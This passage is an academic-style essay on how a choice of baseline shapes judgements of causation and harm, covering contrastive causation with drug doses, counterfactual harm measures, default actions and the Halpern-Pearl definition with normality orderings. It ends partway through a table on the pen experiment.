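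The two accounts also disagree about a version of the first vehicle example in which the agent's arm is about to jerk and shove the vehicle. The agent could stop the spasm but lets it happen. Very few movements would have shoved the vehicle, so by Bennett's count the agent makes it fall. But the spasm would have shoved it without any agency, so for Donagan the agent allows it to fall. Bennett concludes that people have both ideas in mind and speak confidently of allowing only when the two agree.

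Bennett doesn't think the number of movements matters morally in itself. Someone who causes a disaster isn't less to blame just because most other movements would have caused it too. Sepielli, in *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality*, explains how Bennett uses this as a premise. If the difference between "few ways" and "most ways" doesn't matter morally, and that difference is what separates doing harm from allowing it, then doing harm is no worse in itself than allowing it. Woollard accepts a version of Bennett's test but thinks the distinction between doing and allowing harm does matter morally. Either way, anyone who wants to use a baseline to assign blame must justify the weights by something other than the number of movements.

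### Three doses of a drug

In probabilistic theories of causation, a cause is something that raises the probability of its effect. On this view, smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to get it than people who don't smoke. But when there are several ways of not doing something, each with a different result, we need weights to combine those results.

Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, discusses an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Patients with a disease receive a placebo, a moderate dose of a drug or a strong dose, and their chances of recovery are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively. Whether the moderate dose causes recovery depends on how we weight the placebo and the strong dose, since patients who don't receive the moderate dose receive one of those two.

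| Alternative to the moderate dose | Chance of recovery under the alternative | Effect of the moderate dose |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo only | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Strong dose only | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| 90 per cent placebo, 10 per cent strong dose | 0.27 | +0.13 |

If the placebo makes up a share x of the mix, the moderate dose makes no difference when 0.2x + 0.9(1 − x) = 0.4, which gives x = 5/7. The moderate dose therefore promotes recovery only if there are more than five placebos for every two strong doses. Hitchcock objects that whether a moderate dose works should depend on chemistry and human physiology, not on how often doctors prescribe something else. A doctor whose patient can't afford the strong dose would be foolish to withhold the moderate one on the grounds that it prevents recovery.

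Including the moderate dose in the average makes its effect smaller but doesn't solve the problem. With equal weights on all three treatments, the average chance of recovery is 0.5 and the moderate dose has an effect of −0.1, two thirds of the −0.15 it has when the average excludes it. The mode also depends on the mix. If a patient recovers after a moderate dose, the dose had no effect under the equal mix of placebos and strong doses, because recovery is the more likely outcome there. Under the 90:10 mix, recovery is unlikely, so the dose accounts for the whole recovery. The more likely outcome changes at a ratio of four placebos to three strong doses.

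Humphreys' solution is to compare each cause with a neutral state, which in this example is the placebo. Hitchcock replies that some causes don't have a suitable neutral state. Suppose we want to know how a blood pressure of 180/120 affects a person's chance of surviving the next year. If the neutral state is a blood pressure of zero, almost any other value, including a dangerously high one, helps people survive. If the neutral state is the healthiest value, 120/80, then having a healthy blood pressure has no effect on survival. If it is the population average, the effect depends on who else is in the population, and it would be almost contradictory to say that the average fifty-year-old man has dangerously high blood pressure.

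The philosopher Ellery Eells proposed setting the weights by asking what would have happened to the patient otherwise. It might be true of one patient that, if they had not received the moderate dose, they would have had an equal chance of receiving a placebo or a strong dose. This method gives a definite answer, but in a trial that randomly assigns patients to the three groups, the answer is still −0.15. Hitchcock also objects on technical grounds that the statement about equal chances is false for a patient who in fact received a placebo. Under the standard theory of such "if" statements, that patient would have been certain to receive a placebo if not given the moderate dose.

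Eells's calculation measures the effect of the assignment, which is a reasonable thing to ask about. A patient assigned to the moderate group lost an equal chance of getting the strong dose, so the assignment lowered the patient's chance of recovery. But a doctor who asks whether the drug works is asking about the effect of the drug, not of the assignment.

### Naming the contrast

Building on the work of the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin, Hitchcock answers that a causal claim needs a specific contrast, like the "rather than" in the case of Suzy's stolen cake. The moderate dose promotes recovery compared with the placebo and hinders it compared with the strong dose. Both statements are objectively true, and there is no further fact about whether the moderate dose causes recovery in general. People usually leave the comparison unstated because the context makes it clear. When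 a researcher says that a moderate dose works, listeners understand that it works better than a placebo.

In a later paper, Hitchcock gives the example of a golfer who slices the ball badly and gets a hole-in-one. The slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but not compared with hitting the ball squarely. In that case, we would say that the ball went in despite the slice.

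On Hitchcock's view, the full causal information is the function that gives the chance of recovery for each dose, and a comparison of two doses gives only part of it. A doctor who knows this function can weigh the drug's effect on recovery against its side effects and cost, without knowing which dose is neutral or what the patient would otherwise have received. In the box example, the equivalent is the list of outcomes for the three actions, and anyone who has that list can choose an action without summarising it.

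This removes the need for weights when we can name one alternative, but we still have to decide which one. In conversation, the context usually makes that clear, though people can disagree about it, as the factory manager and the people downstream might. A program such as CEHRL has no conversation to rely on, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will compare each action with. If they want a single number for each action, they have to choose either one alternative or a way of combining several.

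Hitchcock also declines to answer when the cause is a mixture. Suppose the chance of surviving without medical complications is 0.2 with the placebo, 0.3 with a moderate dose and 0.1 with a strong dose, which has toxic side effects. Even with the placebo as the contrast, we can't say whether taking the drug at an unspecified dose improves this chance, because the chance for people who take the drug depends on how many of them take each dose. Hitchcock thinks we have no intuition about this case because we learn almost nothing from the comparison about the effects of particular doses.

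A regulator deciding whether to allow the drug may still need an answer. If doctors would prescribe two moderate doses for every strong one, the average chance for patients who take the drug is (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.23, which is better than the placebo. With two strong doses for every moderate one, the average is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.17, which is worse. The regulator's decision covers all these prescriptions together, so here the weights should come from how often doctors would prescribe each dose.

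## Harm and default actions: averaging before or after the comparison

An average such as the regulator's shows how patients fare overall, but not how many a drug makes worse off. Out of ten patients, one drug might save four and kill one, while another saves three and kills none. The average effect is the same, but many doctors would choose the second drug, because medical ethics traditionally puts the duty not to harm patients above the duty to help them. To act on this preference, we have to measure losses separately from gains, which requires a baseline to compare outcomes with.

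On the counterfactual comparative account, the most widely accepted definition of harm, an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it. *The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* contrasts this with a temporal account, on which people are harmed if they are worse off than before, and a non-comparative account, on which they are harmed if they are badly off. Suppose a drug slows a fatal disease without stopping it. The patient is badly off and worse off than before, but would have been even worse off without the drug, so on the counterfactual account the drug did no harm. This account is incomplete until we specify the alternative, since a patient who didn't take this drug might have taken a better one.

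### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson complete the account in *Counterfactual harm* by comparing the agent's action with a default action. The default can be no treatment, a placebo, standard clinical practice, or a policy that chooses different actions in different situations. They represent how well off a person is by a number, the utility U.

If we know what would have happened under both the action a and the default ā, the formulas are:

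harm = max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

benefit = max(0, U(a) − U(ā))

If the default would have given a utility of 8 and the action gives 5, the harm is 3 and the benefit is 0. Usually we know only what did happen, so we average the harm over the outcomes the default might have had:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)), summed over y*

Here x is the situation, y is the actual outcome and y* is a possible outcome of the default. The probability takes the actual outcome into account because that outcome can be evidence about the alternative. The formula for benefit swaps the two utilities. To predict an action's harm before taking it, we also average over the outcomes the action might have.

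Richens and colleagues prove that the two averages satisfy a simple equation:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default

For any single pair of outcomes, the benefit minus the harm is the difference in utility. In the example above, 0 − 3 = 5 − 8. The equality still holds after averaging over many pairs.

An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause extra harm for an equal increase in benefit. To make the agent more cautious, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's harm aversion.

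### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent.

Richens and colleagues give each patient three independent traits to determine who would have recovered without treatment. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. The default action is no treatment.

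| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Benefit minus harm | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after receiving it would also have died without it. Treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients who are both robust and allergic. Any positive λ therefore favours treatment 1.

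Harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. If only treatment 2 is available, its score is 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. An agent with λ above 3 would leave everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, raise this as perhaps the most serious problem for anyone setting policy for a whole population. The loss of benefit can be much smaller, though. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

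The figure of 0.1 for treatment 2 also depends on robustness and allergy being independent. A randomised trial would show that 50 per cent of untreated and 80 per cent of treated patients recover, but not whether the patients who died after treatment would have recovered without it. If none of them would have, the harm is 0, and if all of them would have, it is 0.2. A trial of treatment 1 would produce the same two percentages, so we need to know how the treatments work to tell them apart. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, show that giving harms more weight than benefits generally makes expected utility impossible to determine from data alone, so they work with a range of possible values.

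### The golf clubs

Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides against it. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, so if we compare what Alice did with giving him the clubs, she harmed him. Most people would say she only failed to benefit him. Philosophers call this the failure to benefit problem, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Doing Harm*, are among those who raise it as an objection to the comparative account.

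Richens and colleagues solve this problem by choosing a different default. Alice has no obligation to give Bob anything, so the default is that she keeps the clubs. Since that is what she does, the harm is 0. But if Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over. If having the clubs is worth 1 to Bob and not having them is worth 0, withholding them does a harm of 1 − 0 = 1.

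Alice's action and its physical result are the same in both cases. The verdict changes because she owes Bob the clubs in the second case, so this default comes from prescriptive normality. Frequency can also set the default. In the United States, a waiter almost always gets a tip, so leaving none seems to harm the waiter, but it doesn't seem to in countries where nobody expects a tip.

### When the default is uncertain

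Sometimes there is no single default. Suppose a patient would have seen one of a hospital's other doctors. Sixty per cent of them would have chosen a treatment that gives the patient a utility of 10, and the rest would have chosen one that gives 0. The patient's actual doctor does something else, which gives a utility of 5. We could measure the harm in three ways:

- Compare with the mean. The default is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, so the harm is 6 − 5 = 1.
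- Compare with each possibility and then average. The patient loses 5 with probability 0.6 and gains 5 with probability 0.4, so the expected harm is 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the expected benefit is 0.4 × 5 = 2.
- Compare with the mode. The most likely utility is 10, so the harm is 10 − 5 = 5.

Richens and colleagues' formula takes the second approach, since they allow the default to be random and measure each loss before averaging.

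The order does not matter for plain differences. Averaging the two differences gives 0.6 × (10 − 5) + 0.4 × (0 − 5) = 1, the same as 6 − 5. The results differ only when we replace negative differences with zero. Averaging first then gives a harm of 1, because the possible gain offsets part of the possible loss, while comparing first keeps them separate, as a harm of 3 and a benefit of 2.

The table shows what happens as the actual utility changes.

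| Actual utility | Harm compared with the mean | Average harm | Average benefit | Harm compared with the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The average harm is at least as large as the harm compared with the mean. The two are equal when the actual utility is at or below every possible default outcome, or at or above every one, because then no better default outcomes are offset by worse ones. At a utility of 7, the patient does better than average, so comparing with the mean gives a harm of zero, even though most of the other doctors would have done better.

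Harm measured against the mode again changes abruptly when a different action becomes the most common. If the share of doctors who would have chosen the better treatment fell from 60 to 49 per cent, this harm at a utility of 5 would drop from 5 to 0, while the average harm would fall only from 3 to 2.45.

### Which chance events to average first

To compare before averaging, we must pair each actual outcome with a counterfactual one. The right pairing depends on where the uncertainty comes from. An allergy is a fixed trait of the patient, so it makes sense to ask what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

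The same applies when both outcomes depend on the same luck. In another of Richens and colleagues' examples, Alice has an investment with an average return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can make a trade that adds exactly $10. The market would have moved the same way without the trade, so the trade always leaves Alice $10 better off and the expected harm is zero. If we instead compared her return with one from an unrelated market, the trade would appear to cause about $52 of expected harm, but only because of chance differences between the two markets.

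The pairing is much less clear when the action changes which chance event occurs. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, imagine a choice between a gun with six chambers and one with seven, each containing one bullet. The player's chance of survival is 5/6 with the first gun and 6/7 with the second, so the second is better.

Now suppose we take the first gun as the default, treat the two spins as independent and compare outcomes before averaging. Of the 6 × 7 = 42 equally likely pairs of spins, there are six in which only the first gun would kill the player and five in which only the second would. Choosing the second gun therefore benefits the player in six cases and harms them in five. If we give harms more than 6/5 = 1.2 times as much weight as benefits, the weighted harm is larger, and we should choose the first gun even though it is more dangerous.

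One of Gelman and Mikhaeil's solutions is to average over the spin first and treat the chance of survival as the outcome. The second gun then brings a benefit of 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42 and no harm. This seems right, because nothing about the player determines where the other cylinder would have stopped. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also develops a theory that doesn't assume every counterfactual question has a determinate answer.

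*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends weighting harms more heavily by applying the same numbers to a judge's bail decision. If the judge releases arrested people without bail, 5/6 of them avoid rearrest, and with cash bail 6/7 do. Choosing release no longer looks absurd, but this may be because bail is itself a burden, which we could subtract directly. If that burden were worse than 1/42 of a rearrest per person, release would be the better choice even if we averaged first and gave harms no extra weight.

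### Comparing more than two options

Changing the default from one comparison to the next can make options impossible to rank. *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) gives an invented example with three ways of managing tuberculosis and scores the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
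| No treatment | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 keep latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

However we pair the outcomes, at least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many patients as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment.

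Sawant and Stensrud recommend the interventionist approach, their name for averaging each option's utility before comparing the options. This always gives a consistent ranking, and trial data are enough to compute it. The ranking still depends on the scores. In the preprint of their paper, one reasonable-looking set of scores ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses the order.

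The example is a good reason not to count harmed patients while ignoring how much each one loses, but it doesn't refute Richens and colleagues' method. If no treatment is the default throughout, each option gets a single score for utility minus weighted harm, so the rankings can't form a cycle. The two approaches also agree when harms and benefits have equal weight, because of the equation linking them to expected utility. In a 2024 rejoinder to the causality researchers Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, Sarvet and Stensrud argue that people who accept counterfactual definitions and those who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial cases.

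### A default utility instead of a default action

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that serves as the standard in the situation. They define an action as harmful if it leaves someone below that level and causes a worse outcome for them rather than a better one that another action could have produced. Their definition of causation also covers cases where something else would have produced the same bad outcome.

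Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn this into a number. If d is the default utility, u is the actual utility and u′ is the utility of the better outcome, then:

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

If several alternatives qualify, the definition uses the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20, but a customer has only $5. Leaving $1 harms the waiter by $4, because the customer couldn't have left more than $5. A customer with $30 who leaves $20 does no harm, because the waiter has received the default amount.

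Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring presents worth $15 to $20, a cheaper present is a harm, a more expensive one is a benefit, and one within the range is neither.

They score the two medical treatments differently from Richens and colleagues, taking recovery as the default utility and comparing each treatment with every alternative. Of the 20 per cent of patients who die after treatment 1, 80 per cent would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20 per cent of patients and harms all of them, including the 4 per cent who would have died whichever option the doctor chose, because the treatment killed them rather than the disease.

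### The dispute between the two groups

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is not to treat, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Minimising harm would then mean preferring no treatment to treatment 2, which saves 30 more patients in every hundred. This is a serious objection to minimising harm alone, but Richens and colleagues' agent also takes utility into account, so it leaves patients untreated only if λ is above 3.

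In another objection, a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm, but the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that any action does no harm compared with itself, just as a drug has no effect compared with itself. Someone who asks whether the prescription harmed the patient wants to compare it with no treatment, and that comparison shows the harm.

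Definitions of harm that use a default utility have counterexamples too. Bob has $1, Alice steals it, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $1. If the default utility is having $1, Bob ends up at the default, so the definition implies that Alice did no harm. To count the theft as a harm of $1, we would have to set the default at $2 or more, which Bob had no reason to expect. Richens and colleagues instead compare the theft with no theft while holding Eve's gift fixed, which gives the right answer. But the analyst then has to decide which consequences to hold fixed, and Beckers and colleagues object that this allows too much freedom.

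In a variation on the golf clubs example, Eve robs Bob, but wouldn't have dared to if Alice had given him her clubs. For Eve's robbery to count as a harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after being robbed. But then Alice also counts as harming Bob by keeping her clubs, because giving them to him would have left him better off. If we use default actions instead, we can set a separate default for each person, so that Eve's is not robbing Bob and Alice's is keeping her clubs.

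Richens and colleagues also reject the figure of 16 per cent for treatment 1. Doctors usually call a drug harmful if patients do worse on it than they would have without it. A drug is not harmful just because another would work better for some patients. Comparing a treatment with every alternative would be fairer if the doctor could have known which treatment each patient needed.

A 2026 expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* keeps the criticisms and extends them to Mueller and Pearl, whose approach also takes no treatment as the default. The expanded version doesn't address the repaid theft or robbery examples.

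### Who chooses the default

Under both approaches, changing the default can change the verdict. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps them stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that either cures them (1) or kills them (0). Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent. If the default is full health, their formula gives an expected harm of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the medicine and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the surgery. If the patient is used to the medicine and we set the default at 0.5, the medicine does no harm and the surgery still does 0.05, so the medicine becomes the less harmful option even though the risks and utilities are the same.

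This seems to let people pick whichever default gives the answer they want. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) argues that whether an act harmed a person must have a definite answer, partly because tort law depends on there being one. It disputes the philosopher Alastair Norcross's view that the basic moral facts about harm are only comparisons between an act and particular alternatives.

Richens and colleagues argue that we can't say whether an action was harmful until we know what it is being compared with, as Hitchcock argues for causal claims. Beckers and colleagues likewise consider it a strength of their definition that it can show where a disagreement lies. For example, two people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may simply have different defaults.

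The reply explains why one action can have two correct verdicts, but a court would still have to choose between them. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, tries to narrow the choice by arguing that a situation raises particular questions about what is good for a person, and that only some of the possible acts are relevant to those questions. The philosopher Daniel Immerman has proposed a simpler, fixed rule, which always compares an act with doing nothing to the person. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) rejects this proposal. Such a rule also can't explain how the shop clerk harms Bob, since the clerk does nothing.

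Most recent technical work requires the user to supply the default. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) requires a reference policy because "harm is inherently relative", and suggests that medicine and social policy often have a status quo that can serve as one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures the harm an AI system expects from a decision relative to a default decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead compares pairs of actions and counts the people who would do worse under the action that is better on average.

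An analyst can still pick a convenient default, but some precautions make this harder. The analyst can name the default before seeing the results, use the same one for every option, and report whether another reasonable default would reverse the verdict. In the two-treatment example, changing the default from no treatment to treatment 2 raises the harm of treatment 1 from 0 to 0.16. A patient deciding whether to accept treatment 1 or go untreated needs the figure relative to no treatment, while a patient who could have either treatment needs both figures.

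## Actual causation: the most normal world or a probability-weighted sum

Treatment 2 in the harm example killed some patients who would have died of their disease anyway, so comparing the treatment with no treatment gives a difference of zero for them. Explaining why the treatment still counts as the cause of their deaths requires a theory of actual causation, which covers the causes of a particular event, such as one patient's death, rather than the general effects of a treatment.

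The "but for" test gets many such cases wrong. In the earlier forest fire, either lightning or a match was enough to start the fire. If both occur, neither passes the test, because the other would have started the fire anyway. The test also fails when one cause prevents another from acting. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink while a backup stands ready to poison it if the assassin doesn't. The victim dies of the assassin's poison but would have died without it, so the test doesn't count the assassin's act as a cause.

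### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to look for dependence in changed circumstances. The fire depends on the match if we imagine that lightning didn't strike. Halpern and Pearl have published several versions of their definition, and *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes them as still the most influential account of actual causation. In the 2005 version, an event caused an outcome if it passes four tests:

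1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can change the event, and if necessary set some other variables to values we choose, so that the outcome doesn't happen. The imagined world that results is the witness.
3. If we keep the event and make only the other changes, the outcome still happens. It must also happen if we make only some of those changes, or if we put any variables on the path from the event to the outcome back to their actual values.
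4. No smaller part of the event would pass the other tests.

The match passes because, if we remove the lightning, the forest burns with the match and doesn't burn without it. The fourth test rules out "dropping a match and sneezing" as a cause, because dropping the match is enough.

In the poisoning case, let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the drink, R be 1 if the backup is ready, B be 1 if the backup poisons the drink, and D be 1 if the victim dies. The equations are B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). The actual values are A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If we hold B at 0 and change A to 0, the victim lives, so the assassin's poison is a cause.

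The backup's readiness, R, isn't a cause of the death. The death depends on R only if we set A to 0, and the third test then requires the victim to die even when B goes back to its actual value of 0. With A = 0 and B = 0, nobody has poisoned the drink and the victim lives, so R fails the test. That verdict is right, since the backup never poisoned anything.

### The antidote that nobody needed

An assassin has poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard, knowing nothing of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote didn't cause the survival, but it passes all four tests.

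Let P be 1 if there is poison in the coffee, N be 1 if there is antidote, and S be 1 if the victim survives. Then S = max(1 − P, N), and in fact P = 0, N = 1 and S = 1. If the assassin had used the poison, the victim would have lived with the antidote and died without it. That world is a witness, so the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival.

The equation has the same form as the one for the forest fire, with the absence of poison in place of the lightning and the antidote in place of the match. In both cases, two conditions held and either was enough for the outcome. A theory based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote like the match, but most people judge the two differently.

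A more detailed model can separate the two cases. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The antidote neutralised none, so it now fails the third test for the same reason as the backup's readiness. They consider this arguably the better solution here. But *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) points out that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

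Changing the definition also helps only partly. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. Since there was no poison, we can't suppose there was, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause. But then neither the lightning nor the match alone causes the fire, only the two together. The paper also describes a variant that no version of the definition handles, in which the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote again counts as saving the victim, even though it had put the victim in danger.

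### Ordering worlds by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock keep the four tests and add a normality ordering on worlds, where a world assigns a value to every variable in the model. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. As a guideline, one world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical in some respect, the two are incomparable rather than equally normal.

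People typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee. The actual world contains antidote but no poison, and the witness contains poison but no antidote. Each world is more typical than the other in one respect, so they are incomparable. The witness therefore doesn't count, so the antidote is not a cause.

The assassin's change of heart has the same witness, so it isn't a cause of the survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock don't find this especially counterintuitive, but someone who credits the victim's survival to the assassin's conscience might.

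Incomparability matters here. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives each world a number, higher for less normal worlds. A world gets 0 if it contains neither poison nor antidote, 1 if it contains one of them, and 2 if it contains both. Halpern concludes that the antidote is not a cause because the witness is less normal than the actual world. But the witness and the actual world each contain exactly one of the two substances, so both get 1, and a witness that ties with the actual world still counts. The numbers give the intended answer only if we also assume that poison is less normal than antidote.

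Halpern considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than the actual world. But then, if a candidate won an election by six votes to five and all ways of voting were equally normal, no voter would have caused the victory, because no witness would be more normal than what happened.

Numbering worlds this way works better in another of Halpern's examples. A hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to treat a patient called Billy forgets, so Billy stays ill. Any of the other 99 could have treated him, so under the plain definition all 100 doctors caused his illness. Halpern gives a world in which the assigned doctor treats Billy a 1, a world in which nobody treats him a 2, and a world in which another doctor treats him a 3. The actual world is a 2, so the witness for the assigned doctor, a 1, counts, and the witnesses for the other 99, all 3s, don't.

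The guideline is not enough when one variable depends on another. Suppose two bodyguards want to look like heroes. One adds the antidote, and only then does the other add the poison. The actual world has both substances and the witness has only the poison, so if we compare only how typical the events are, the witness is more normal and the antidote is still a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock instead rank how the second bodyguard might behave. Someone who adds poison only after the antidote is deceitful, while someone who adds it regardless is a murderer, which is less typical. The two worlds are then incomparable, so the antidote is not a cause. Most people give the same answer, but we reach it only by ranking the bodyguard's intentions as well as the events.

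### Grading causes by their best witness

A cause can have several witnesses, and a witness is best if no other is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock grade causes by comparing their best witnesses. They expect people to be most willing to call something a cause when its best witness is more normal than those of rival causes.

Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen and no match, which is ordinary, so the match counts as a cause. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match and no oxygen, which is much less normal than what happened, so the oxygen doesn't count as a cause. The oxygen would count as a cause in a laboratory chamber that normally contains none.

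The grades can also explain why causes seem to fade over a long chain of events. In one of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, a lit match ignites a cask of rum on a ship, the ship burns, its insurer loses a fortune, and a ruined insurance executive commits suicide. The suicide depends on the match only if there is rum nearby, other flammable material, an insurance policy and a mentally unstable executive, all of which Halpern and Hitchcock treat as atypical. The suicide depends on the insurer's loss as long as the executive is unstable. The loss therefore has a more normal best witness than the match, which makes it a better cause.

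### How this resembles the modal baseline

Under both methods, only one highly ranked possibility determines the answer. The answer can also change abruptly. A cause with only one witness stops being a cause if we rank that witness just below the actual world, much as the modal baseline switches when a majority becomes a minority.

The best witness need not be the most common outcome of the alternative actions. In the bomb scene, where only moving right avoids injury, staying had no effect relative to the modal baseline. With a normality ordering, we look only at worlds in which the agent escapes injury and check whether one of them is normal enough. If moving right is as normal as staying, then staying caused the injury. Adding fifty more harmful actions, or near-copies of the same action, would change neither that witness nor the verdict, although near-copies can shift both the mode and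 the average.

### Two pens and a missed message

The pen case is the best-known example of norms affecting judgements about causes. Professor Smith and an administrative assistant each took a pen, though only the assistant was allowed to, and the receptionist was left without one. Assistants usually took pens, and so did professors, despite the receptionist's repeated emails reminding professors of the rule.

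The experiment comes from Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). Each participant rated only one claim, either that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did. On average, they agreed with the claim about the professor and disagreed with the one about the assistant. Halpern and Hitchcock report an average for the professor equivalent to 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while *Cause and Norm* reports 5.2, but the gap between the professor and the assistant is large either way.

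The pens run out only if both people take one, so the shortage depends equally on each of them. The worlds we need are these:

| World | Professor takes a pen | Assistant takes a pen | Pens run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness for the professor | No | Yes | No |
| Actual world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Witness for the assistant | Yes | No | No |

If assistants typically take pens and professors typically don't because of the rule, the professor's witness differs from the actual world only in that the professor obeys the rule, so it is more normal than the actual world. The assistant's witness differs only in that the assistant leaves a pen that assistants usually take, so it is less normal and doesn't count. Only the professor therefore counts as a cause of the shortage, which matches the ratings.

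This derivation depends on the rule outweighing the professors' habits. If typicality meant frequency alone, the world in which Smith leaves the pen would be less normal than what happened, and Smith wouldn't be a cause. A single ordering combines the rule and the habit without showing how much each contributed.

Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment and found a smaller but still statistically significant gap, with average ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant on the scale from 1 to 7. When they changed the story so that professors could take pens too, the professor's average fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude from this pattern that people judge causes partly by comparing them, which fits their idea of grading causes against each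 other.

But their rule about witnesses has an awkward result in the changed story. If both groups may take pens and usually do, both witnesses are less normal than the actual world. Under the rule, neither person then caused the shortage, even though it wouldn't have happened if either of them had left a pen on the desk.

The pen case alone doesn't settle how much frequency matters. Drawing on later experiments, Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012) argue in *Two Types of Typicality* that the usual view of frequency's role is seriously mistaken.

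### Adding up the probabilities

Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, agree that normality influences causal judgements but object to using a single ordering for it. They represent frequency by ordinary probabilities and record norms separately, as the probabilities that events would have if people or things behaved as they should. Where there is a norm, its probability replaces the ordinary one. Their measure of how strongly an event caused an outcome is:

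causal strength = P(outcome fails if we prevent the event) × P(event doesn't happen)

The first probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which the outcome does not occur once we prevent the event. The other factor measures how abnormal the event was, so an event that was certain to happen has a causal strength of zero.

In the pen example, Beckers and Vennekens suppose that the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8. Preventing either from taking a pen would certainly have prevented the shortage, so the first factor is 1 for both. Beckers and Vennekens require only that the probability that the rule gives to a professor taking a pen be much less than 1. The table uses 0.1 as an example.

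| | Professor | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
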